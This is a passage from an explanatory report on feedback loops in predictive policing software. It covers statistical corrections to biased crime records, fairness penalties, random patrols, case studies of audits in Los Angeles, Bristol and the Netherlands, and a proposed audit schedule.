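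There is firmer evidence of a related problem, that police records can omit the part software played. Laperruque describes AI-prompted car stops in which the true reason came out only through drivers' inquiries and court proceedings. He also cites a Chicago police training slide on facial recognition that told officers, "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence." These cases concern what officers chose to leave out, and they don't show that drafting tools make such omissions worse. But a tool that drafts from the audio of a traffic stop would presumably repeat the reason the officer gave the driver, even if the real reason was a flag from other software.

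## Corrections to the data and the patrol plan

Retraining can't separate crime from police work if the records mix the two. Researchers have proposed changing the records before they reach the model, the model itself, or the patrol plan. Each remedy assumes that something stays constant, but offenders may be changing it.

### Discarding some of what officers find

An area that gets 90 percent of the patrols will produce about 90 percent of the discoveries, even if it has no more crime than its neighbour. Ensign and colleagues therefore discard discoveries from each area with a probability equal to its chance of a patrol. Suppose officers have a 10 percent chance of finding a crime on any day in either area, and follow a 90–10 split for 1,000 days:

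| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a patrol | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes discovered | 90 | 10 |
| Share discarded | 90% | 10% |
| Records kept | 9 | 9 |

In the urn, this means drawing a second ball after each discovery and adding the new ball only if the second one is the other colour. The average daily change in A's share becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta x] = \frac{x(1-x)\,\big[(1-x)\lambda_A - x\lambda_B\big]}{N+1}$$

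The repair makes the direction of this change depend on the current split as well as on which area has more crime. The bracket is zero when $x$ equals A's true share of crime, and $x$ tends to fall when it is above that share.

Statisticians call this rejection sampling. Another version keeps every record but weights it by the inverse of the patrol probability, a method that Horvitz and Thompson introduced for surveys in 1952. Each discovery in A counts as 1/0.9 and each one in B as 10, so both areas come to 100, the number officers would have found in each by patrolling there every day. But B's total is based on only ten records, so chance alone would typically change it by about 30, compared with 10 for A.

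Ensign and colleagues tested the repair on PredPol's formula in 300 simulated years of policing in Oakland. Each day they refitted the formula to the previous 180 days of incidents and sent police to one of two regions by a weighted draw. Without the repair, the patrol shares swung widely and did not settle at the right values. With it, the busiest region's share was still noisy but hovered around the correct value, which was 56.7 percent against the second busiest region and 61.0 percent against the randomly chosen one. The repair only filters the formula's input, so a department could apply it without access to the vendor's code.

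The filter works slowly where patrols are most skewed. If two areas have equal crime, it keeps half of all discoveries when patrols are split evenly, but only about 2 percent when they are split 99 to 1.

### Patrol logs and places without patrols

The filter needs the probability that officers actually visited an area, which may differ from the plan. If the plan sends them to A on 90 percent of days but they go there on only 60 percent, they will discover 60 crimes in A and 40 in B over the 1,000 days. Filtering by the plan keeps 6 of the crimes in A and 36 of those in B, so B appears to have six times as much crime as A. The need for records of actual patrols is a serious practical obstacle, since most of the departments The Markup contacted had no usable patrol logs.

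Every place also needs some chance of a patrol. If police go only to the top-ranked cells, the filter discards every discovery there, and there are none from other cells to keep. Even a weighted draw causes problems on a large map, because a discovery in a cell with a 1 in 200 chance of a patrol would count 200 times. Ensign and colleagues expect their method to extend to many areas but warn of difficulties with such small probabilities.

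Reports from residents need no filter, because residents make them regardless of where the officer is. If the system discards some of the discoveries and keeps all the reports, the records stay in proportion to crime. Ensign and colleagues also give more weight to reports from the area the officer did not visit. This step seems unnecessary. If discoveries and reports otherwise count equally, combining it with the discarding would give the first Oakland region about 55 percent of patrols instead of 56.7.

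The repair can't correct unequal reporting, because a patrol probability contains no information about who calls the police. If residents of the first Oakland region reported only half of their incidents, both the unrepaired and repaired urns would send the region 44 percent of patrols. The repair also can't correct for crime being easier to see in one area than in another. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions may fail when reports and discoveries no longer reflect actual crime.

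### Training on reported incidents only

A department could instead exclude incidents that officers discovered themselves. This doesn't require patrol logs, but each record must show who reported the incident. The model would then have almost no data on drug possession, which a department might consider an advantage.

The method assumes that residents report the same share of crimes everywhere and that patrols don't change that share. The Bogotá simulation showed how inaccurate a forecast can be when reporting rates differ between areas. Mohler, Raje and colleagues give a reason to doubt the second assumption in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing* (2018). In poor districts with too few officers, residents may grow cynical about the police and stop reporting crime. Even with no discovered incidents in its data, a model trained on reports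 would then lower the district's score, and the district would get even fewer officers, creating a feedback loop.

Vendors often select records by type of offence rather than by who reported them. SoundThinking's ResourceRouter mostly models the FBI's "Part I" crimes, a list of serious offences, because victims or other citizens report most of them. Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues (2024) describe this approach in *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management*. Two of the five researchers work for SoundThinking. The team uses calls to the police as a stand-in for crime and acknowledges that people call less if they don't trust the police.

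### Calibration with victim surveys

Surveys can estimate how much crime goes unreported. But when Akpinar and colleagues divided the forecast for each district of Bogotá by its reporting rate, the hot spots were often in the wrong cells.

PredPol's aftershock formula suggests a second reason for this, besides the differences in reporting within a district. Suppose each burglary directly sets off 0.2 more on average, and victims report half of them. Dividing the forecast by one half gets the total about right, but the formula still adds short-term risk only around the reported burglaries, and none around the other half. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) allows for the missing crimes while fitting a Hawkes process, the family of models to which PredPol's formula belongs. Methods of this kind test parameter values by simulating crimes,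 deleting the ones victims would not report, and comparing the rest with the real records. This can improve the estimates of $\theta$ and $\omega$, but it can't recover the address of an unreported burglary.

Good surveys are also expensive. To estimate a reporting rate of 20 percent to within five percentage points, a city needs responses from about 250 victims in each district. If 13 percent of residents have been victims, that takes about 1,900 interviews per district, or 36,000 across Bogotá's 19 districts. The survey Akpinar and colleagues used had less than a third as many. Victim surveys also do not measure drug possession.

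### Fairness penalties

Mohler, Raje and colleagues leave the records alone and change what the model optimises. Two of them, Mohler and Brantingham, are the PredPol founders. They start with the aftershock formula but let each cell's background rate depend on its past crime and on how many White, Black and Hispanic people live there. For each group $m$, they calculate $p_m$, the amount of patrol per person if police visit the top-ranked cells every day. They then choose the parameters that maximise

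$$L - \chi \sum_{m > m'} (p_m - p_{m'})^2$$

where $L$ measures how well the model fits the crime records and $\chi$ sets the price of unequal patrols. If $\chi$ is zero, this is an ordinary crime model.

They trained both versions on Indianapolis crime from 2012 and used each to pick 50 cells a day in 2013, for four types of crime. Under the ordinary model, Black residents received 1.5 to 2.5 times as much patrol per person as White residents, and Hispanic residents 2 to 4 times as much. The penalty made patrol per person nearly equal across the groups, except for assault and burglary, where the Black and Hispanic figures stayed 20 to 35 percent higher.

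The penalty reduced accuracy. The researchers used an index that divides the share of crime in the chosen cells by their share of the area, so random cells score 1. The penalised model scored between about a quarter and 70 percent lower than the ordinary one. Wheeler (2018), in *New preprint*, tried a strict limit on inequality instead of a penalty and found a similar loss. In his hypothetical example, the limit cuts the patrol plan's yield from 30 crimes to 17. Wheeler thinks the most a department could realistically promise is that the software won't make existing disparities worse.

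Whether this is a real loss depends on how accurate the crime records are. If they overstate crime in Black neighbourhoods, some of the lost accuracy was only accuracy at predicting where police record crime. But if people there really are victims more often, equal patrols take protection away from them. Mohler, Raje and colleagues raise both possibilities without trying to decide between them, and the penalty provides no way to tell which is true.

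Equal patrol per resident is also only one definition of fairness. In *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018) instead define it as giving offenders roughly the same chance of being caught in every district. For example, one district of 10,000 people might have 100 offenders and another of the same size might have 300. The rule requires equal patrols in both if officers stop people at random, but about three times as many in the second if they stop only offenders. Real policing is somewhere in between, so a department would have to know how well its officers pick out offenders before it could apply the rule.

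### Removing variables that correlate with race

ResourceRouter uses about 150 variables, including weather, past crime and the location of businesses. Einarsson and colleagues measured how much each contributed to the forecast and how closely it tracked the racial make-up of an area. They removed the variables that scored too high on a combination of the two, retrained the model, and repeated the process, stopping after five rounds or once accuracy fell by more than 10 percent. In four cities, accuracy did not change significantly. They most often removed the poverty rate, the share of rented homes and median household income.

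This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers had added extra census variables to the standard model so that the method would have more to remove, so it is unsurprising that removing such variables did little harm. The model can also stay accurate because other variables carry the same information, and Einarsson and colleagues admit that patrols might then go to the same places as before. They report the model's accuracy and which variables were removed, but not whether patrols moved.

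ResourceRouter also has features that change the patrol plan directly. A timer limits each visit to 15 minutes, and the software can block a box until the officer has visited others. This spreads patrols out, but only among boxes the model has already chosen. The software also logs where officers went and for how long, which is the data Ensign's repair needs. Einarsson and colleagues consider the two methods compatible.

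### Learning from random checks

Unlike the other corrections, exploration collects evidence from places where the model would not have sent patrols. Elzayn and colleagues show why this can require many officers. In their model, two officers can catch at most two offenders a day, so a district where they always catch two might have two offences a day or twenty. They prove that a method guaranteed to find a fair allocation under any pattern of crime must at some point send a vast number of officers to each district in turn.

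The problem gets easier if daily offences follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. The average number of offences can then be estimated from the share of days when officers catch fewer offenders than they could handle. If two officers catch fewer than two offenders on 41 percent of days, the district averages about two offences a day. In tests on Philadelphia crime records, a method that simply followed its best current estimate converged quickly. But the tests treated those records as the true amount of crime, and the method assumes that the pattern of offences never changes.

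Tax authorities have much more experience of exploration than police. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of returns alongside the ones it suspects. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains that the IRS uses the random audits both to estimate unpaid tax and to train the score that selects suspicious returns. The IRS doesn't train the score on its audits of suspicious returns, so the score's earlier choices don't feed back into it. A police force could do the same by training its model only on data from randomly assigned patrols.

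Henderson and colleagues, some of whom work for the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could do both jobs. They treated random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a small tax system, in which each method chose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000.

| How the method chose returns | Tax recovered | Bias in estimated misreporting | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
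| Highest predicted yield | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest yield, plus some at random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| At random, with better odds for riskier returns | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The third method, the researchers' own, groups returns by predicted risk and selects at random within each group, with a higher chance of selection in the riskier groups. Every return has a known chance of an audit, so the researchers can weight the results by the inverse of that chance, as in Ensign's repair. The method raised about 5 percent less revenue than always picking the returns with the highest predicted yield, a difference within the margin of error.

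Its estimates are right on average but often far off in any one run. Its typical error, counting both bias and spread, is about 31 percent, compared with 19 percent for the method that never explores. It does better over repeated estimates, because random errors tend to cancel out while bias remains.

Random audits also burden people who have done nothing wrong. Of 600 audits chosen entirely at random, about 319 found nothing, 100 more than when audits were chosen for the highest predicted yield. The researchers' mixed method led to only about seven more than choosing by predicted yield.

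Such checks can be easy for agencies to cut. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* suggests that decision makers may not explore because they care more about short-term results. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports in *Tax Gap* (2024) that the IRS's research sample shrank from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to 4,000 for 2021. Only 1,500 of the 4,000 were drawn at random from all returns, and AI models helped select the other 2,500 for their likely yield. The IRS blamed declining resources and said the smaller sample would make its estimate of unpaid tax less certain. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the IRS's research group has since lost 63 employees who worked on AI.

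Random selection also can't reveal what examiners overlook. GAO reports that adjusting for evasion that examiners missed raised the IRS's estimate of individuals' underreported tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year.

### Random patrols and random searches

A police force that used a small share of its patrols to explore random places would miss few additional crimes. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, PredPol's boxes captured 4.7 percent of crimes and random boxes captured 1.0 percent. Moving a tenth of PredPol's boxes to random places would have lowered the total to about 4.3 percent, or four fewer crimes captured out of every 1,000.

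But officers on a random patrol learn much less than a tax examiner, because an audit covers a whole return and a patrol covers only the minutes an officer is there. In a box with one crime a month, an officer would have to make more than 2,000 random twenty-minute visits, on average, to be present for one. For burglary, random patrols are therefore more useful as an experiment, in which the department compares victims' reports from places that did and did not get the patrols.

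Officers can find hidden offences faster by searching people, but exploration through random searches is hard to justify. If 2 percent of the drivers a system does not flag are carrying contraband, police would have to search about 750 of them at random to estimate that rate to within one percentage point, and about 735 would have nothing. A random patrol car imposes far less on the people it passes, but it can still lead to stops. A department that only wants to measure crime could therefore tell officers on random patrols not to make discretionary stops.

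### When offenders respond

Ensign's repair assumes fixed crime rates. Suppose two areas would have equal crime without police, but constant patrols would cut crime by 30 percent in A and not at all in B. Under the repaired urn model, A eventually gets about 46 percent of the patrols, matching its share of the remaining crime. Although the records are now accurate, the system sends more than half of the patrols to B, where they prevent no crime.

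Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Dynamic Assignment*, go further by modelling how policing affects both arrests and serious crime. They estimate a hidden level of criminal activity in each police beat and divide officers accordingly. In a simulation with two beats, this came closer to the best possible allocation than urn-based rules did. However, they generated the simulated data from their own causal model, and they assume that short-term patrols do not change the hidden level, which is false if offenders respond by moving to the next beat.

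The other corrections also treat moving quantities as fixed:

| Correction | What it treats as fixed | What happens when offenders respond |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents only | Willingness to report | Scores follow crime that moves, but fall wherever patrols work |
| Victim surveys | Reporting rates since the last survey | The survey still measures crime independently, but too late to follow changes within weeks |
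| Fairness penalty | Past crime records | Patrols stay equal, but protection from crime may not |
| Removing variables | How the remaining variables relate to crime | The forecast drifts like any other |

Equal treatment today can conflict with equal outcomes later. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024), like several other studies, simulates incidents whose frequency depends on how much attention each location gets. In this study, the method with the best short-term fairness was among the worst on long-term fairness and overall performance.

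Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, trained a program by trial and error in a simulation of this kind. It found more incidents and treated locations more fairly over time than hand-designed rules did. This training was possible only because the simulation already contained a rule for how incidents respond to attention. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) likewise assumes that whoever allocates the attention knows that rule. A police department doesn't know it, and training a program by trial and error in a real city would expose residents to the program's errors.

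*Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret* (2021) studies learning when past decisions change later rewards, but it assumes that an option's rewards change only when someone chooses that option. Patrols can break this assumption by displacing crime to streets that police never chose to patrol.

Random patrols are the most reliable correction because they let a city measure how crime responds to patrols. If the city picks cells for extra patrol by lottery each month and compares victims' reports from those cells with reports from the others, it can estimate how much crime patrols prevent in different kinds of places. Crime that moves into the comparison cells will distort the result, as the researchers in Bogotá feared, so the city also needs comparison cells far from any extra patrol. If offenders learn as quickly as drivers did at Rajasthan's fixed checkpoints, an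 estimate from spring may be wrong by autumn, so the city would have to keep running the lottery for as long as it used the model.

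## Auditing a system that keeps learning

A test before purchase evaluates the current model, which was trained on records from earlier patrols. Once officers follow its forecasts, later versions are trained on different records, and offenders may have changed their habits too. In the Baltimore simulation, PredPol had lost its early lead in accuracy by the end of the 300 days.

A model can also change because it loses some of its data, and a good audit result for the earlier version then doesn't show that the new one works. In Bristol, England, the city council and Avon and Somerset Police had a model that scored children's risk of sexual exploitation, using police, council and other public records. According to Wilding and Burgess, in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, the police later wanted scores for children across five council areas.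 They couldn't reach data-sharing agreements with the other councils, so they switched the model to police data alone. Council staff then noticed that children they knew to be vulnerable were missing from the results, and by June 2023 the council had stopped using the model.

### The records an auditor needs

When the non-profit Social Finance reviewed the Bristol project in 2023, it wanted to test the scoring models itself. It had to abandon that part of the evaluation because it could not find the source code or the list of variables.

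To rerun an old forecast, an auditor needs a dated copy of the model and the data that trained it. For a system that refits every night, a force can save space by keeping the code, the settings and a log of when each incident entered the database or changed. Other records show what happened after the forecast:

| Record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Who reported or discovered each incident | How much of the training data depends on patrols |
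| Which predictions officers saw and followed | Whether the forecasts changed police work |
| Where all patrols went, and when | Whether crime fell where officers actually were |
| Crime in places without extra patrols | Whether the model misses crime, and whether crime moved |
| Predictions that police never saw | What happens without a police response |

The last row provides a comparison group. For person-based systems, auditors also need the dates when each person was added to and removed from a list, and a record of what officers did about that person. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* describes how, in tools that predict domestic violence, a case looks low-risk if police prevent an attack but nobody records the intervention.

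### The Los Angeles inspector general's review

In 2018 the Los Angeles Police Commission, the civilian body that oversees the LAPD, asked its inspector general to examine PredPol and LASER. LASER combined patrol zones that analysts drew around gun violence with a list of "Chronic Offenders". The inspector general's office published its findings in *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). The department cooperated and opened its databases, but the inspectors still could not determine whether either program reduced crime.

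There were two conflicting measures of patrol time for PredPol. One came from a dashboard made by the software company Palantir, which relied on officers to enter a code each time they arrived at or left a box. The other came from PredPol's own site, which used automatic vehicle locations. For 2018, the Palantir dashboard recorded 3,877 hours in the Devonshire area, while PredPol's site recorded 901. In the Harbor area, the dashboard recorded 9 hours and the site recorded 373.

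Officers could forget to enter the codes, but the automatic data had problems too. The two boxes where officers spent the most time contained police facilities. The data also included five visits of more than ten hours when, according to their logs, the officers were working elsewhere. Because of these discrepancies, the inspectors did not analyse patrol time and crime by area or by quarter. Across the city, Palantir's count of patrol time rose by 41 percent from 2017 to 2018, and vehicle crime fell by 3 percent. These figures provide almost no evidence about whether PredPol worked, because the counts were so unreliable and there was no comparison group.

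The inspectors also looked at 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes in January 2019. About 74 percent lasted less than a minute, so most were probably officers driving past. The average visit lasted a little over three minutes, compared with about twenty in the trial that had seemed to support the software. Even if that trial had been conclusive, it would not have tested PredPol as the LAPD was using it by 2019.

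Three LASER zones contained police facilities, and cars parked there accounted for up to a third of all patrol time recorded in the program's zones. Violent crime fell by 5 percent inside the zones and 4 percent outside them. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven police areas and the same or worse in six.

According to the review, LASER fed police contacts back into a person's ranking, adding one point for each "quality police contact" in the previous two years. Staff said this meant a stop record that mentioned a gun, so a routine check would not have raised anyone's score. The department later proposed dropping these points.

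No one can tell from the database whether listing people led to more points, because it marked each of its 637 people as active or inactive without giving dates. The inspectors read about 2,250 updates on these people, and for about half of the updates they could not tell whether the program had prompted the police activity. They also asked for the bulletins on 101 people and received none for 42, because the department had no policy on keeping bulletins.

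The list's racial make-up roughly matched that of people arrested for violent crime. This is weak evidence of fairness, because violent-crime arrests added points to people's scores, so any bias in arrests would affect both sides of the comparison. The inspectors also did not test PredPol for a feedback loop, which would have required tracking how concentrated its boxes became over the years. The department announced changes to PredPol seven months after the review (Los Angeles Times, 2019) and dropped it the following year.

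### What different audits can find

**Simulation on local data.** *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* recommends that a city simulate a system on its own records before adopting it, and list the neighbourhoods where the forecasts may exaggerate or understate crime. In Baltimore, the neighbourhoods where forecasts might exaggerate crime included Sandtown-Winchester and Canton. A simulation can show that a model is poorly suited to a city's records before officers stop anyone because of its forecasts. It can't show whether officers will follow the forecasts, and its results depend on assumptions about how police and offenders behave. A city should therefore vary the assumptions and distrust any result that depends on a single one, such as that each officer detects half the crimes nearby.

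In a randomised staggered trial, every district eventually gets the system, but a lottery decides which ones start first. Comparing the districts that have started with those still waiting can show whether the system changes crime, arrests or the records themselves.

LASER was introduced in stages, but the areas were not chosen by lottery. In 2015 the department expanded it to three areas that had seen a lot of violent crime the year before. Crime often falls after an unusually bad year, so those areas might well have improved anyway. Drawing lots among the candidate areas would have given the city a much better comparison for little extra money. The evaluations also came from LASER's research partner, a company that had helped design the program and received about $413,000 of the roughly $900,000 in grant spending.

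A staggered trial loses its comparison group when the last district joins. Like the Los Angeles PredPol trial, it can also miss a feedback loop if it is short or if all the districts feed one database.

**Continuing checks.** The Baltimore study measures concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For $n$ districts in order from least to most patrolled, it is

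$$G = \frac{1}{n}\left(n + 1 - 2\,\frac{S_1 + S_2 + \dots + S_n}{S_n}\right)$$

where $S_i$ is the total patrol time in the $i$ least-patrolled districts. If four districts get 10, 20, 30 and 40 hours, $G$ is 0.25. If the split changes to 5, 5, 10 and 80, it rises to about 0.58.

A rising coefficient could mean that the loop is concentrating patrols or that crime has become more concentrated. The coefficient also stays the same if two districts swap their shares of patrols. Auditors should also divide each district's share of patrols by its share of crime, using victims' reports or a survey to measure the crime.

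If the records show who reported each incident, auditors can test for the loop more directly. They can train a second copy of the model on residents' reports alone and never show its forecasts to officers. If the two copies agree at first but the live one then shifts towards places where officers discover a lot of crime, those discoveries are the likely cause. The comparison can't detect unequal reporting, because that distorts both copies.

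Checks for change also miss a system that is wrong from the start and stays that way, like the urn with equal crime rates. They raise false alarms too. If each of Los Angeles's 21 police areas were tested once a month at the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about one alarm a month. Requiring a deviation to last three months would remove nearly all of these.

Auditors can read the records of individual stops to check whether a prediction prompted the stop and whether the officer had separate legal grounds. The Los Angeles inspectors read the bulletins and found a related problem that crime statistics would never have revealed. The city attorney had approved a warning that being listed was not a reason to detain someone, but one area's bulletins carried instructions to stop the person or, in later versions, to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so".

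If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen stops and find no violations, the true rate is probably below 1 percent, provided that the records are honest. Reviewers would miss a stop made on a tip from the Border Patrol if the officer recorded it as ordinary traffic enforcement. Police also may not fix the problems that reviewers find. A federal monitor oversees New York City's stop-and-frisk policies, but *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) notes that the monitor's recent reports still describe problems with how officers conduct stops.

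### Audits in the Netherlands and England

The Dutch police used their Crime Anticipation System to forecast crime by neighbourhood from 2015 to 2025. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that only three of the nine algorithms met all its basic requirements, and that the police did not check their system for bias. The lack of checks does not show that the forecasts were biased. The auditors recommended regular checks during both design and use.

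According to *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, an entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, the police phased the system out from December 2025 after evaluating it. In *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)*, the member of parliament El Abassi (2026) asked whether it had ever had clear goals, measurable criteria for success or formal quality standards. If it had none of these, no audit could have determined whether ten years of forecasts had succeeded. In reply to another question, the justice minister, van Weel (2026), said that the system gathered no data itself and drew on earlier crime reports. That would make it less exposed to runaway feedback, but still vulnerable to unequal reporting.

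The Dutch police also stopped using a tool that had been predicting individuals' future violence since 2015. They had never evaluated whether it worked, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Police cease using algorithm that predicts future violent behaviour*.

Auditors may not know which systems exist. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems at 70 organisations. The police used 23, more than any other organisation. Only 5 percent of the systems were in the public register, and organisations had an incentive to classify their own systems as low risk.

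In England, Avon and Somerset Police say they monitor deployed models regularly and turn them off when appropriate. Wilding and Burgess obtained more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 of the force's models and gave them to Eticas, an AI auditing firm. Eticas concluded that most of the models wrongly flagged a high proportion of people. Fewer than one in ten of the people flagged by a model for predicting burglars would offend. The force replied that it had never deployed that model and that an automated process had kept scoring it from an old file. So the scores alone did not show which models had affected anyone.

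The force also had a "bias check app", which found no significant difference between the average risk scores of white people and people of colour. Eticas objected that this does not test for discriminatory outcomes. For example, two groups could both have an average predicted risk of 30 percent, while 30 percent of one group and 15 percent of the other go on to offend. The app would report no difference, even though the second group's predicted risk is twice its actual rate of offending.

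Some audits lead police to change what they do. Essex Police paused live facial recognition in March 2026 after a study it had commissioned found that the system performed differently for Black people. The case involves facial recognition rather than crime forecasting, but it shows the value of testing a system already in use.

### Proposals for stronger audits

*Demand Limits on Police AI*, a petition by the British civil-liberties group Liberty, calls for compulsory independent testing before deployment, continuous monitoring afterwards, and a named person accountable for every AI-assisted decision. It also demands a traceable record of how each decision was reached, and opposes the use of any system that can't be audited.

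Traceable records would have helped in Bristol and Los Angeles, but auditors can't detect a feedback loop from them alone. An auditor could trace every box on a map to the correct incidents and the correct formula even as patrols drifted further from where crime actually occurs. The continuous monitoring that Liberty demands would detect this drift only if the monitors had a measure of crime that does not depend on patrols. Liberty's list does not mention such a measure.

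Independent audits matter because the people who promote a system may also judge it. Britain's new PoliceAI body, backed by £75 million, will help police forces adopt AI tools. Its host, the College of Policing, also tests such tools, and the college's chief executive wants the ones that work to spread "like wildfire". Northumbria University researchers who mapped police AI in England and Wales recommend independent national evaluation and compulsory public registers. The public seems to want outside checks too. CENTRIC's *Citizen Consultation on the Police Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which drew on more than 10,000 people, reports a need for independent oversight of every deployment.

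*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* proposes involving affected communities before a force chooses a system. In a one-day workshop, 15 police, 11 community representatives and 4 academics discussed 13 uses of AI in small groups. All three groups that rated hot-spot mapping called it a medium risk, acceptable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. They objected to using arrests as the main data and to treating more arrests as success. All four groups that rated individual risk assessment objected to the idea itself and called it unacceptable.

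That difference is useful to an auditor because better data and testing could answer the objections to hot-spot mapping, but a more accurate score would not satisfy people who reject scoring individuals at all. The workshop also asked how a police force would define and measure success, which is what El Abassi wanted to know about the Dutch system.

The organisers recruited mostly through a police race-equality programme, so people who refuse to work with the police were absent. They warn that citing the results as community approval of any technology would misuse their work.

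### Cost, secrecy and offenders

Chohlas-Wood, a former director of analytics at the New York City Police Department, points out that reforms ask busy staff to scrutinise their work more closely, and that hiring enough people to do so would be prohibitively expensive. This is a serious objection for a small department. PredPol was free in Los Angeles at the time of the review, so any proper audit would have cost more than the software.

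The department was already paying an estimated $1.8 million a year for the Palantir applications that tracked LASER patrols, among other things, yet it still counted cars parked at police stations. Checking a small sample of the logs would have revealed this cheaply. Choosing the order of a planned rollout by lottery also costs little, and reviewers can read a random sample of stops instead of all of them. A good victim survey is the most expensive item, but neighbouring forces could share one.

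Police also worry about revealing their methods. When someone asked Avon and Somerset Police about predictive and facial recognition technology, the force limited its answer to "overt use". Police interviewed in earlier research saw transparency as important for public trust but also raised operational concerns. As of 2025, only two police forces had published entries in the UK's algorithmic transparency register, which is voluntary for them.

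Offenders could exploit some disclosures. PredPol's boxes moved so little that a car thief could have learned a lot about where police were likely to be from even a month-old map. Publishing the formula is much less risky, and PredPol's founders did so. Random patrols make disclosure less useful to offenders. Offenders can learn a fixed routine without any disclosure, as drivers in Rajasthan seem to have done.

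Auditors can see the detailed records in confidence while the public sees totals. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General did much the same. It published patrol hours and visits for each police area, and described LASER's target sites as "liquor store" or "park" without giving addresses.

Gikay (2026) makes a different objection, that banning police technology keeps police from gaining the experience needed to use it safely. He notes that British police have arrested more than 900 wanted people in a year with facial recognition and conducted two independent audits of how equitably it works. Some effects can't be measured without using a system, which is a good argument for a limited trial with a comparison group but a weak one for deploying the system everywhere and auditing it later.

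### A possible audit schedule

The following schedule is a synthesis of the evidence, and its numbers are judgements that a city would need to adapt.

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Before purchase | Define success. Count local crime records by source. Simulate at least two years of use under different assumptions about reporting, discovery and deterrence. |
| First 18 months | Start in districts chosen by lottery and keep others as a comparison. Train each district's model only on its own records. Survey victims at the start and end. |
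| Every day | Save what is needed to rebuild the forecast, the predictions officers saw, and all patrol locations and times. |
| Every month | Check a sample of patrol logs against vehicle locations. Compare patrol shares with reported crime, and the live model with the copy trained only on residents' reports. |
| Every three months | Have outside reviewers read 300 random stops in predicted places or of flagged people, and check any bulletins. |
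| Every year | Repeat the victim survey. Have an independent auditor rebuild several old forecasts. Publish totals for each district. |
| After a change in software, data sources or recording rules | Test the new version before officers use it. |

If the trial finds a benefit and the system expands, the city should keep assigning some patrols at random, since the comparison districts will be gone. It should investigate any district whose share of patrols stays unusually high for three months relative to its reported crime. If an auditor can't rebuild an old forecast, or two counts of patrol time differ by more than about 10 percent, the city should suspend the system until it fixes the records. If the trial finds no fall in the crime that victims report in the survey, the city should stop using the system.

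## Legal limits and public control over what the system pursues

Auditors can check whether a predictive policing system meets its aim, but someone else has to choose that aim. A city that stops using a system because surveys show no fall in crime has already decided that the aim is fewer victims. Police can also judge a system by its arrests, by how many of its forecasts come true, by recorded crime, or by the burden on residents. A feedback loop makes some of these aims look easier to meet than they are.

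### Choosing a measure of success

Suppose a town has one patrol, which can go to a park where people use drugs or to a street with 20 burglaries a month. Nobody reports the drug use, but victims report 60 percent of the burglaries. In the park, officers search 100 people a month and arrest 25 for possession. On the street, they search four people, arrest one burglar whose victim had already reported the crime, and prevent five other burglaries.

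| Monthly measure | Patrol in the park | Patrol on the street | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 25 | 1 | Park |
| Recorded crimes where the forecast sent police | 25 | 9 | Park |
| All recorded crimes | 37 | 9 | Street |
| Burglaries, from a victim survey | 20 | 15 | Street |
| Searches that found nothing | 75 | 3 | Street |

Scoring patrols by arrests or successful forecasts favours the park, because both measures reward officers for what they discover. Retraining a model that ranks places by recorded crime would not correct this. With the patrol in the park, the records show 25 crimes there and 12 on the street, so the model keeps the patrol in the park. If the patrol had started on the street, the records would show nine crimes there and none in the park, and the model would keep it on the street.

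Recorded crime is lower under the better plan here, but police can also lower it without helping anyone. If the patrol stayed at the station, police would record 12 crimes, compared with 37 when it patrols the park. If residents then lost faith in the police and reported only 45 percent of burglaries, the total would fall to nine, the same as with a patrol that prevents five burglaries.

A victim survey avoids both problems, but it is slow and misses offences without an individual victim. A plain count of victims also gives a stolen bicycle the same weight as a stabbing. Criminologists sometimes weight offences by seriousness, for example by the usual sentence, but weighted police records still omit unreported offences, however serious.

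Reducing the burden of policing on residents can't be a city's only aim, since having no police would eliminate that burden. It works better to cap the burden while pursuing another aim. For example, a city could aim to reduce harm to victims, as measured by a survey, while capping the number of searches that find nothing and tracking residents' trust.

People may reject a system even when its aim is benign. In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, five groups of police, community representatives and academics rated tools that predict who will become a victim of crime. Three groups rated the tools a medium risk, and two rated them unacceptable.

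### Whether patrols should match crime

In their proof, Ensign and colleagues use patrols allocated in proportion to crime as the benchmark, as do most simulations of the feedback loop. This benchmark helps detect skewed records, but allocating patrols this way is the best way to prevent crime only under special conditions.

Suppose each doubling of patrol time in an area prevents the same number of additional crimes. Apart from very short patrols, the total number prevented is then, up to a constant,

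$$\sum_i a_i \ln h_i$$

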